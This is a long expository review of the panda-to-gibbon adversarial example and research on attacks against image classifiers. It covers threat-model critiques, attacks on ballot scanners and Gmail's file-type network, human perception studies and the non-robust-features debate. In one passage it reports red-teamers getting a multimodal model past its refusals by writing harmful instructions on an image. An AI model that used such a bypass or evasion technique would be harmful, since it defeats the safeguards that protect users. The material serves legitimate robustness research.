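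The baseball-bat picture and the panda also appear together in a report for members of the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (updated November 2020). The report credits the panda figure to page 61 of Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses. It first notes that image classifiers had reached an error rate of 2.5%, compared with about 5% for people, then uses the panda to illustrate the classifiers' "capacity for failure".

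The Congressional Research Service keeps the worm label and the exact 99.3% confidence score, but describes the static as "random distortion". This contradicts the point of the experiment, in which the researchers caused the error on purpose with a method they expected to work. The wording also affects the policy argument, because the figure appears in a section on predictability, about AI that fails in unexpected ways, where a reader would naturally take the gibbon label for an accident.

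A few pages later, under "Exploitation", the report does connect such errors with adversaries. It carefully notes that the researchers who used tape to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign had its algorithm and training data, while the MIT team in the machine-gun example had neither. The report uses both cases to support a call for better data security, cybersecurity and testing. These recommendations are reasonable, though data security would do little against an attack like MIT's.

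*Adversarial Attack*, an entry in a handbook from TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI, introduces the panda in almost the same words as OpenAI's post. It connects the figure to transport, medical imaging and surveillance, explains that the perturbation is made from the signs of the gradient, and names GoogLeNet as the network. But it repeats the post's mistake of describing the perturbation as calculated to make the network answer "gibbon". The researchers chose no target, which Goodfellow certainly knew, since he co-wrote both the paper and the post.

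The panda image wasn't made to produce a particular wrong label, which matters when it is compared with road signs. In an article in *Deception Research* (2021), an issue of the US National Security Agency's technical journal, James Holt and Edward Raff use a cat that a network labels "guacamole" as their example instead of the panda. They concede that this doesn't seem like a big deal, but argue that it should be taken seriously because machines increasingly act on such labels. An attacker who can choose which wrong label the network gives can therefore control what the machine does. Getting a network to give a chosen label is harder than getting it to give any wrong one, and the method behind the panda rarely worked for this in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

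Holt and Raff also report results for their own defence, which applies random changes, such as blurring, to every picture before the network classifies it. A strong attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to zero, while their network still classified 16% of pictures correctly under a similar attack. When they ran the network several times on each picture, combined the results by vote and took the top five labels, the correct one was among them 70% of the time. Attackers who wanted a particular wrong label succeeded every time against the ordinary network and less than 1% of the time against theirs.

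### Harmless animal, confident error, dangerous sign

Most of these accounts begin with a machine that mistakes one harmless animal for another and is nearly certain of its answer, then turn to self-driving cars. The animals make the error easy to grasp without frightening anyone, and the car gives readers a reason to care. The accounts differ in how the car gets a stop sign wrong. In OpenAI's version, the car mistakes it for a yield sign, and in Wired's, for a speed limit sign, while Dickson wrote that small changes could make stop signs invisible to a car's vision system.

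The panda and sign examples have different strengths, which the order obscures. The change to the panda was invisible but went directly into the network as numbers. The change to a sign has to work through a camera, and the versions researchers tried used tape or stickers that any driver could see. Together, the examples suggest an attack that is both invisible and physical, which neither demonstrates.

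The table shows what seven of the publications tell readers about attacks and defences.

| Publication | Examples besides the panda | Attacker's access | Success rate in numbers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Science, *Fooling the machine* | Stop sign, hidden voice commands | With and without knowledge of the network | 97% and 84% | Adversarial training |
| OpenAI | Printed washing machine, stop sign | Explains attacks through a substitute | None | Several, with reasons why they fail |
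| Technica Curiosa | Baseball bat, Tay | Implies knowledge of the network | None | None, but proposes a new kind of AI |
| MIT Technology Review | Stop sign, Tesla | Missing | 95% and 50% | A new way of training |
| The Next Web | Turtle, stop sign | Attacker sees confidence scores | None | Adversarial training, combined networks |
| Congressional Research Service | Stop sign, machine guns | Clear for both, missing for the panda | None | Security and testing in general |
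| Communications of the ACM, *When Images Fool AI Models* | Stop sign, chatbots | Missing | None | Adversarial training, layers of defence |

The seven pieces cover defences more consistently than they cover the attacker's access to the model. Ceurstemont reports a researcher's view that progress on defences had flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years. When the pieces do mention access, they are often describing a different attack. None states plainly that the people who altered the panda could read all of GoogLeNet's parameters, although Launchbury comes close.

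News articles and institutional publications most often leave out the attack's success rate, and readers can easily mistake the panda's 99.3% for one. MIT Technology Review wrote that if you add a little noise to a picture of a panda, a system will classify it as a gibbon "with nearly 100% confidence", which a reader could take to mean that the attack nearly always works. The percentage is GoogLeNet's confidence in its label for a single picture, and would be the same even if the attack had failed on the next hundred pictures.

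## The 2018 critique co-written by the figure's author

Goodfellow helped to link the panda to road signs in 2017, but a year later he co-wrote a paper that challenged the link. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined how researchers justified their work on defending classifiers against small changes. Four of the five authors, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain, and the fifth at Princeton. They found well over fifty recent papers that followed much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may alter it by up to a fixed amount, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. Many of these papers gave security as their motive but rarely discussed a real system that anyone would attack in this way.

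Gilmer and colleagues object to later papers that kept the panda paper's rules but presented their results as security work. They list the panda paper itself among the works that had no security motive.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit to the classifier, from the most restricted to the least.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | What limits the attacker |
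|---|---|---|
| An indistinguishable change to a given input | None that the authors found compelling | Nobody may be able to see any difference |
| A content-preserving change to a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers must still be able to enjoy the match |
| Any non-suspicious input | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras while guards watch | The disguise must look like a real, mostly uncovered face |
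| Any input with the required content | Email spam | The message must still deliver its advertisement |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Nothing, apart from what the attacker can physically make |

People who pirate boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it because they want to see the fight. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original against which anyone could notice a change.

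*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found no compelling example of a real product, service or system in which the attacker had to make an indistinguishable change. It acknowledged that many attackers would benefit from subtlety, which makes an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different picture, and a defence that works only against invisible changes prevents neither.

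They also doubted that the usual limits on changes to pixel values capture what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes many pixel values so much that these limits would normally forbid it.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Attacks on stop signs were perhaps the most common justification for this research. Suppose someone wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction. To do this with a subtle adversarial example, they would have to compute a pattern, print it, attach it to the sign and hope that it fools a network they may never have seen, from every distance and in every light. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. They include a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground and note that this attack requires no knowledge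 of machine learning and would succeed every time, in any light.

Knocking over a road sign would always defeat the sign classifier, but it wouldn't necessarily cause a crash. Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions lack signs they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers therefore have to make cars that stay safe when the classifier fails, which would also give some protection against altered signs. Subtly altering a sign is a better attack than knocking it over in some circumstances, because nobody would report the sign for repair. But an attacker doesn't have to be subtle.

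Other popular examples have similar problems. Researchers had proposed a licence plate that traffic cameras would misread, but a person may review the photograph, and a driver can instead buy a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate. They had also proposed a cheque that a cash machine would read as a larger amount, but a bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would notice the discrepancy, so ordinary forgery might work better.

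Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking each set of rules against what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. If its error rate is p, the chance of at least one mistake in n independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a classifier has an error rate of 5%, an attacker who tries 20 photographs has a 64% chance of finding at least one that it misclassifies. Many of the defences reviewed in the paper made classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Users had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that identifies whether a picture contains a hot dog, in much the same way. One used a photograph of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

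Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper includes his view under his name. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM, the method behind the panda, leads to only a vanishing fraction of all possible images, but it finds an error on most undefended networks with very high probability. Whether a defence is worth its cost should therefore depend on how often attacks happen. If it loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points on attacked ones, it pays off when the share of attacked inputs, q, satisfies

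$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A defence that Goodfellow had helped to develop gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost otherwise, so a company that expects attacks to make up less than 7.1% of its inputs would do better with the undefended network.

### The panda as an attack

The panda attack belongs in the first row of the table, which has no real example. It made an invisible change to a given photograph, using full access to the network, and didn't aim for a particular wrong label. The figure doesn't specify an attacker, and it is hard to think of anyone who would gain from having a panda classified as a gibbon.

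Suppose a website used GoogLeNet to block pictures of pandas. A user determined to post one could crop it, scribble on it or pick another photograph, and keep trying until one got through. Gilmer and colleagues tried something similar on handwritten digits by drawing a single line across each image at a random angle. The network had the strongest known defence against small changes to such digits, but they typically needed only six tries to fool it, without using its parameters.

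### Goodfellow's fruit fly

Goodfellow had made some of the same points in May 2018, in a keynote at a security workshop in San Francisco. In notes published a month later, he called small-change attacks "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He described them as useful for basic research but "not a current, applied security problem".

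Goodfellow explains that the changes are kept small so that researchers know the correct label. Scoring a classifier on an altered picture requires knowing what the picture shows, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn a panda into anything else, the original label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. He says it is a common misconception that the changes were meant to be imperceptible. He would prefer to test classifiers on every possible image, but he has no way to label them all.

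This fits the 2014 experiments on digits, in which the changes were easy to see, but it fits the panda less well. The caption called the perturbation "imperceptibly small", and most of the figure's effect comes from that, so readers had good reason to think that invisibility was the point.

The need for labels also explains why the 2014 paper limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the overall distance between two images. Goodfellow compared the two measures on images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. By overall (straight-line) distance, a certain 4 and a certain 9 were only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 from its original, though still plainly a 4. By the largest change to any pixel, the noisy 4 was only 0.3 from its original, and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart. At least for noise of this kind, it is therefore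 safer to assume that a changed image keeps its label when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel.

Goodfellow's newer definition of an adversarial example, any input designed to cause a mistake, doesn't mention the size of the change to the input. It covers a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had looked for a strange setting that would confuse the model, and he didn't alter any pixels. He also says that an input can fail to fool the model and still be an adversarial example, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

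David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, spoke at the same workshop. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, quoted the new definition from Goodfellow's talk earlier that day and criticised the one based on small changes to an input. Every classifier has boundaries between classes, so some inputs will always lie close to one. Evans also objected that the small-change definition treats every adversarial example as equally valuable, although some take far less computation to make. An attacker who can choose the starting picture will choose an easy one, and on small colour photographs one standard attack needed 82 rounds of computation on average but only 3.6 for the 20 easiest pictures.

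For malware, Evans proposed that the altered file need only do the same harm as the original while passing as harmless. A program built on this idea made random insertions, deletions and replacements in 500 malicious PDF files and kept the versions that still worked. One particular insertion alone got 162 of the 500 files past a detector.

### The case for the toy problem

The critique's own logic gives a good reason to study small changes. A defence that fails against them will also fail against an attacker who has the same knowledge and may make larger changes, because that attacker can still make the small ones. Testing a defence against small changes is therefore a simple way to rule out many bad defences. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports successful attacks on seven of nine defences that a major machine-learning conference had just accepted.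 Some of them had only hidden the gradient from the attacker.

Passing the test proves much less. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would solve the small-change problem and also work on inputs that are harder to score. Instead, the best results came from training networks directly on the test, and the protection didn't extend beyond it. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the same well-defended digit network. When they altered the background freely but left the digit readable, the network got every image wrong.

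There is also a serious argument for giving the attacker full access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Full access allows the strongest attacks, so it gives the most accurate measure of a defence, and a fixed limit on the changes lets researchers compare defences. The panda attack's full access and fixed limit are both unrealistic, but a laboratory test doesn't have to copy a real attack.

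Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the defences himself, made a broader argument in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. He showed them a picture of a cat that a network labels "guacamole" after an invisible change, and told them "This is not a real threat." But he thought it pointed to something fundamental, because it is easy to make any such model fail badly in situations that matter. Attacking a model is also a good way to estimate its worst case. If someone trying to make the model fail can't, it won't fail that way by chance.

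The argument doesn't work in reverse, because an attacker's success doesn't mean the failure is likely to happen by accident. Random noise would probably not have made GoogLeNet misclassify the panda. The picture is evidence about GoogLeNet's worst case but gives almost no information about how often it fails in ordinary use.

Carlini was also struck by how hard the toy problem was. He described a defence presented at a leading security conference, where researchers reported that attacks raised the network's accuracy from 92% to 100%. Carlini changed one character of their code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. By his count, researchers had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very little progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise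 reports that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, has levelled off. Carlini acknowledged that the problem may be too hard, since the attacker knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

### Adverts and ballots

Gilmer and colleagues left open the possibility that someone would find a realistic case for invisible changes. A candidate appeared within months in *AdVersarial* (2018), which describes attacks on ad-blockers that recognise adverts by their appearance. Nearly imperceptible changes to adverts, or to the labels that mark them, fooled classifiers of this kind. Publishers have an obvious motive for such attacks and want the advert to keep looking good, but customers don't compare it with an unaltered version, so a visibly different background would work just as well. The attack therefore only has to preserve the advert's content, as with the boxing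 match.

Paper ballots are a better candidate. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, consider an attacker who takes control of a company that prints ballots for US elections. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name so that a counting machine reads it as filled. Voters handle the ballot before the machine does, so the pattern has to escape their notice. The attacker could plausibly have full access to the classifier, since voluntary federal guidelines call for manufacturers to disclose how their machines classify a bubble. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) extends the scenario to an attacker who can only submit images to the classifier and see its outputs.

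Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, worked out how many ballots the attacker would need. Suppose the pattern favours candidate A, who is behind. If a voter chooses A, the pattern makes no difference. If the voter leaves the contest blank, A gains a vote. If the voter chooses B, the machine sees two filled bubbles and, under the rule the researchers assume, rejects the vote, so B loses one. Each doctored ballot therefore cuts B's lead by one vote unless the voter already supported A. If B leads by a share Δ of all ballots and A's true share is p_A, the attacker draws level on average by doctoring a share

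$$p_c=\frac{\Delta}{1-p_A}$$

If B has 49%, A has 47% and 4% of voters leave the contest blank, this is 0.02/0.53, or about 3.8% of the ballots. The attacker would need somewhat more to be confident of winning, and still more if the pattern sometimes failed.

Mahmood and colleagues found that printing and scanning drastically weakened the attacks, although some remained strong enough to swing a very close race. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot bubbles. Attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel, as in the panda figure, were among the most effective on the computer, but on paper they did worse than attacks that limited the total change across all pixels or the straight-line distance from the original image.

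The scenario remains hypothetical. Both teams attacked common model types that they had trained themselves, not any machine used in an election, and in 2025 no manufacturer had yet been certified under the guidelines that require disclosure. In the example above, about half of the doctored ballots would also register as votes for two candidates, and anyone who checked them by hand would find only one filled bubble. Even so, the scenario meets the 2018 challenge better than the stop sign does, because a visible mark would reveal the attack. The bubble only has to look normal, but since all the bubbles on a ballot should look alike, that comes close to requiring an indistinguishable change.

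### What real attackers do

Industry researchers at a seminar in July 2022 kept telling their academic colleagues that real attackers guess. Some of those present then looked for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from a working detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords. In one month, the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, most of which didn't resemble anything in its training data. The team examined 100 pages closely and found tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching company logos, according to the summary in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

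This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use gradients. The team started from pages that had left the detector unsure. An attack like the panda's leaves a classifier almost certain of the wrong answer, so it wouldn't appear among them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but were the last to submit a solution, while the team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on adversarial machine learning. Researchers usually measure the effort behind such an attack by the number of attempts, which ignores the attacker's time. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences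 that they found at leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money.

More recent work mostly supports the critique. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test Microsoft's AI products by attacking them, report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods or better. One model that accepts images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions visibly on an image. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks without access to the model work less well on commercial cloud services than published success rates of over 95% suggest. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and doesn't add a new search.

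The best counterexample is an attack on Gmail, although it was carried out by researchers, not criminals. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agree that attackers rarely use gradients, because there is usually an easier way. Gmail, however, used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network, so an attacker could read the same parameters that Gmail used, just as the 2014 team could read GoogLeNet's. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, and with Gmail's permission the researchers showed that such files could get past the whole system. Google has since deployed their defence, which lowers the attack's success rate to 20% even when 50 bytes are changed.

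Nasr and colleagues counted the changed bytes to measure how hard the attack was, not because the attack had to be subtle. People decide the correct label for a picture, and they often see it when the machine classifies it. A malicious file, however, is malicious whatever it looks like, and an attacker could change a thousand bytes as long as the file still ran.

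## Studies of what people and machines see in adversarial images

Researchers have tested, mostly with other pictures, versions of three claims that the panda figure seems to support, and none holds up completely. The claims are that people see what is really there, that the network responds to nonsense, and that the static means nothing.

### Sixty-three milliseconds

Attacking a person is harder than attacking GoogLeNet because nobody can compute a gradient for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer instead, hoping that a picture altered to fool many networks at once would also fool people. They used ten networks trained on ImageNet and gave each an extra first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They then altered each photograph over many steps until the networks favoured a chosen wrong label. Colour values could change by up to 32 grey levels,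 compared with about one for the panda. People could see the changes, but with enough time they could generally tell what the photograph showed.

The 38 participants looked at a cross on a screen. A picture replaced it for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. They saw the pictures so briefly that they made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which made small effects easier to detect. Brief viewing also limits the brain's use of feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and the ten networks had no such feedback.

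A strong perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a picture worse. To check this, the team turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of change the same but meant the pattern no longer lined up with the photograph. The upside-down versions changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the normal attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the normal versions, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes.

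In another test, both available answers were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the label favoured by the perturbation more often than chance, a preference that poor image quality can't explain. When the team sorted the answers by speed, this bias was significant only for the faster answers.

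Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the normal perturbations in the first result raised people's error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down ones. They also repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, and found error rates of 13.5% with the normal perturbations and 8.9% with the upside-down ones. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from perturbations that happen to cover useful parts of the animal. This concern is serious for changes of 32 grey levels but doesn't arise with the panda.

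### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran's team included Goodfellow and Shlens, two of the three researchers who published the panda figure. In their main experiments they removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment online. They saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat. Both copies showed the same real subject, so participants couldn't choose between them by recognizing it.

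The team ran three versions because each had a weakness that the others could address:

- In one, the photograph really did show a cat, and the networks' confidence in "cat" was higher for one copy than for the other. The question was a natural one, but people might simply have picked the sharper copy.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This matched the amount of change, but one copy could still look more distorted. A separate check indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.
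- In the last, one copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People gave different answers about the same pair depending on which of the two the question named, so they weren't just choosing the clearer or more damaged picture. The drawback was the strangeness of the question, which could be which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

In all three versions, people chose the networks' favoured copy more often than chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the version with cat photographs and 5 to 7 in the other two. With changes of only two grey levels, people chose that copy on 52% of trials in the last version, while a network that the team hadn't used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%.

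A simple model makes the gap clearer. Suppose a viewer detects the pattern on a share s of trials and guesses on the rest. The viewer then chooses the favoured copy with probability

$$p=s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

For people, p = 0.52 gives s = 4%, and for the network, p = 0.853 gives about 71%. The model is crude, since a faint pattern might instead slightly influence every choice, but it shows how small an effect 52% is.

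The panda's perturbation is close to two grey levels, so its size alone doesn't put it beyond human vision. But it came from one step on one network, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues optimised their patterns over many steps against six networks and made them work under random rotation, resizing and shifting. When asked what a single picture showed, their participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 grey levels.

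A further experiment suggests that patterns made with some networks influence people more than others. The team altered photographs to fool either convolutional networks, such as GoogLeNet, or self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly. When asked which picture looked more like the target, people reliably preferred those made with self-attention networks. These perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edges. A faint outline could more plausibly influence a person than static could.

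### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a machine's mistakes. They told most of their 1,800 online participants that a machine sometimes labeled pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. The pictures included the patterns and static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved in 2014. Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures.

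Zhou and Firestone reported that 81% to 98% of participants, depending on the experiment, did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine.

| Pictures | Choices | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, with a random second label | 2 | 74% | 50% |
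| Evolved patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, with every label | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differed most when people had 48 pictures and 48 labels. Someone guessing blindly would match the machine once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as better than chance, along with half of those with exactly one. A blind guesser has a 36% chance of no matches, which is (47/48)⁴⁸, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. So if everyone had guessed blindly, about 45% would still have counted as better than chance (26% plus half of 37%). The real figure was about 90%, so people were not just guessing, but none of the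 335 participants in these two experiments matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels harder to rule out. One evolved pattern contained a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labelled it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. The researchers asked people to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include such a curve. Across ten pictures like this, agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives it was 49.8%. People seem to have used colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network selected one label out of 1,000.

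Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this objection. They pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a classifier can't express the difference because it has to choose a label, as did the people in their experiments. This is a good reason not to treat every strange label as evidence that a classifier sees images differently from people. The classifier's 99% confidence is harder to explain this way.

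They didn't test the panda, and doubted that people could see a gibbon in it even if "gibbon" were one of only two choices. But they thought this might reveal more about eyes than about how the brain recognises objects. A network receives the exact pixel values, while a person views them on a screen and has limited sensitivity to contrast. They also argued that some such changes never reach the screen, but whether that is true depends on how the files were saved, which is unresolved. If the perturbation is too faint for the eye, comparing people with networks isn't a fair test of how each interprets what it receives.

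Elsayed and colleagues note that people find no meaningful structure in the panda's perturbation even when it is magnified enough to see, as readers can check in the middle panel of the figure. So poor eyesight can't be the whole explanation.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

A pattern that means nothing to people can still help identify what a photograph shows. The 2014 paper had attributed the panda's misclassification to the network's nearly linear response to small changes in the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether the patterns behind such errors also help networks classify images correctly.

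They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over images. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change δ:

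$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called "non-robust". Training rewards a network for correct labels, whether or not people can see the features it uses.

To test whether non-robust features exist in real photographs, the team made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
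2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule. Under such a rule, "cat" might be the target for every dog and "deer" the target for every cat.
3. They altered the photograph slightly, so that the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They gave it the target's label. A picture that still looked like a dog now had the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
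6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network did far better than a person would expect. The team tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
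| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the most convincing evidence, even though its accuracy is the lowest. In the example above, every training picture that visibly showed a cat was labeled "deer", so a network that learned only what people can see would label an ordinary cat "deer". To label it "cat", the network had to use the faint patterns in the pictures of dogs labeled "cat". Those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

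This suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same faint clues, and an attack that alters those clues will affect them all. The team trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures from one original network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those pictures.

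Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to make new versions of the training photographs that kept mostly the features that network relied on. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than usual, so the difference came from the pictures rather than the training method.

### Features, bugs or copying?

The online journal Distill published six comments on the work in August 2019, with replies. Its overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two commenters were sceptical at first but independently rebuilt the experiment and got it to work. The disagreement was over how to interpret the experiment.

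In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. With random targets, the visible subject of a picture doesn't help the new network predict the label, so even a slight trace of the target could help. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on robust features alone. After training on the random-target pictures, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it classified only 6.81% correctly. The 63.3% result for random targets therefore overstates the role of non-robust features, but this kind of leakage doesn't explain the 43.7% result for the fixed rule.

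Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network could learn from mislabelled photographs without the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, until it was right on 63.1% of test photographs, then had it label the training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with the wrong labels classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Wallace argued that the wrong labels contained information about the first network, so the second was partly copying it.

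He also used a network that could read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on these pictures and their labels, correctly read 91.04% of real digits.

Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this kind of copying supports their view. They argued that if the first network relied only on accidents of its training set, a copy would do badly on new photographs. They suggested that a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network could learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake, and the link is often correct.

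Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, the other sceptic who had rebuilt the experiment, found a more serious limit. He looked for changes that would fool one network but leave ten others, trained for the same task, with the right answer. If L is a network's error, f the target network and f₁ to f₁₀ the others, the attack minimises

$$L(f,x',y_{\text{wrong}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y_{\text{right}})$$

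where x′ is the altered picture. Anything that looks like a real clue to the wrong class would probably mislead the other ten, so the second term discourages it. The attack still worked on the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack of the same strength. When Nakkiran trained a network on the resulting pictures, labelled by a fixed rule, it classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. The standard attack gave 23.7%.

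Nakkiran also made adversarial examples from data with no subtle clues to exploit. His pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple classifier could separate the two classes even if an attacker changed every pixel value by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01.

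An adversarial example may exploit a real clue or only a quirk of one network. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples couldn't be bugs. They had argued that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because networks would still use clues that people can't see. They also used Nakkiran's pictures to answer Wallace. The labels on those pictures matched the first network's answers, yet a second network trained on the pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

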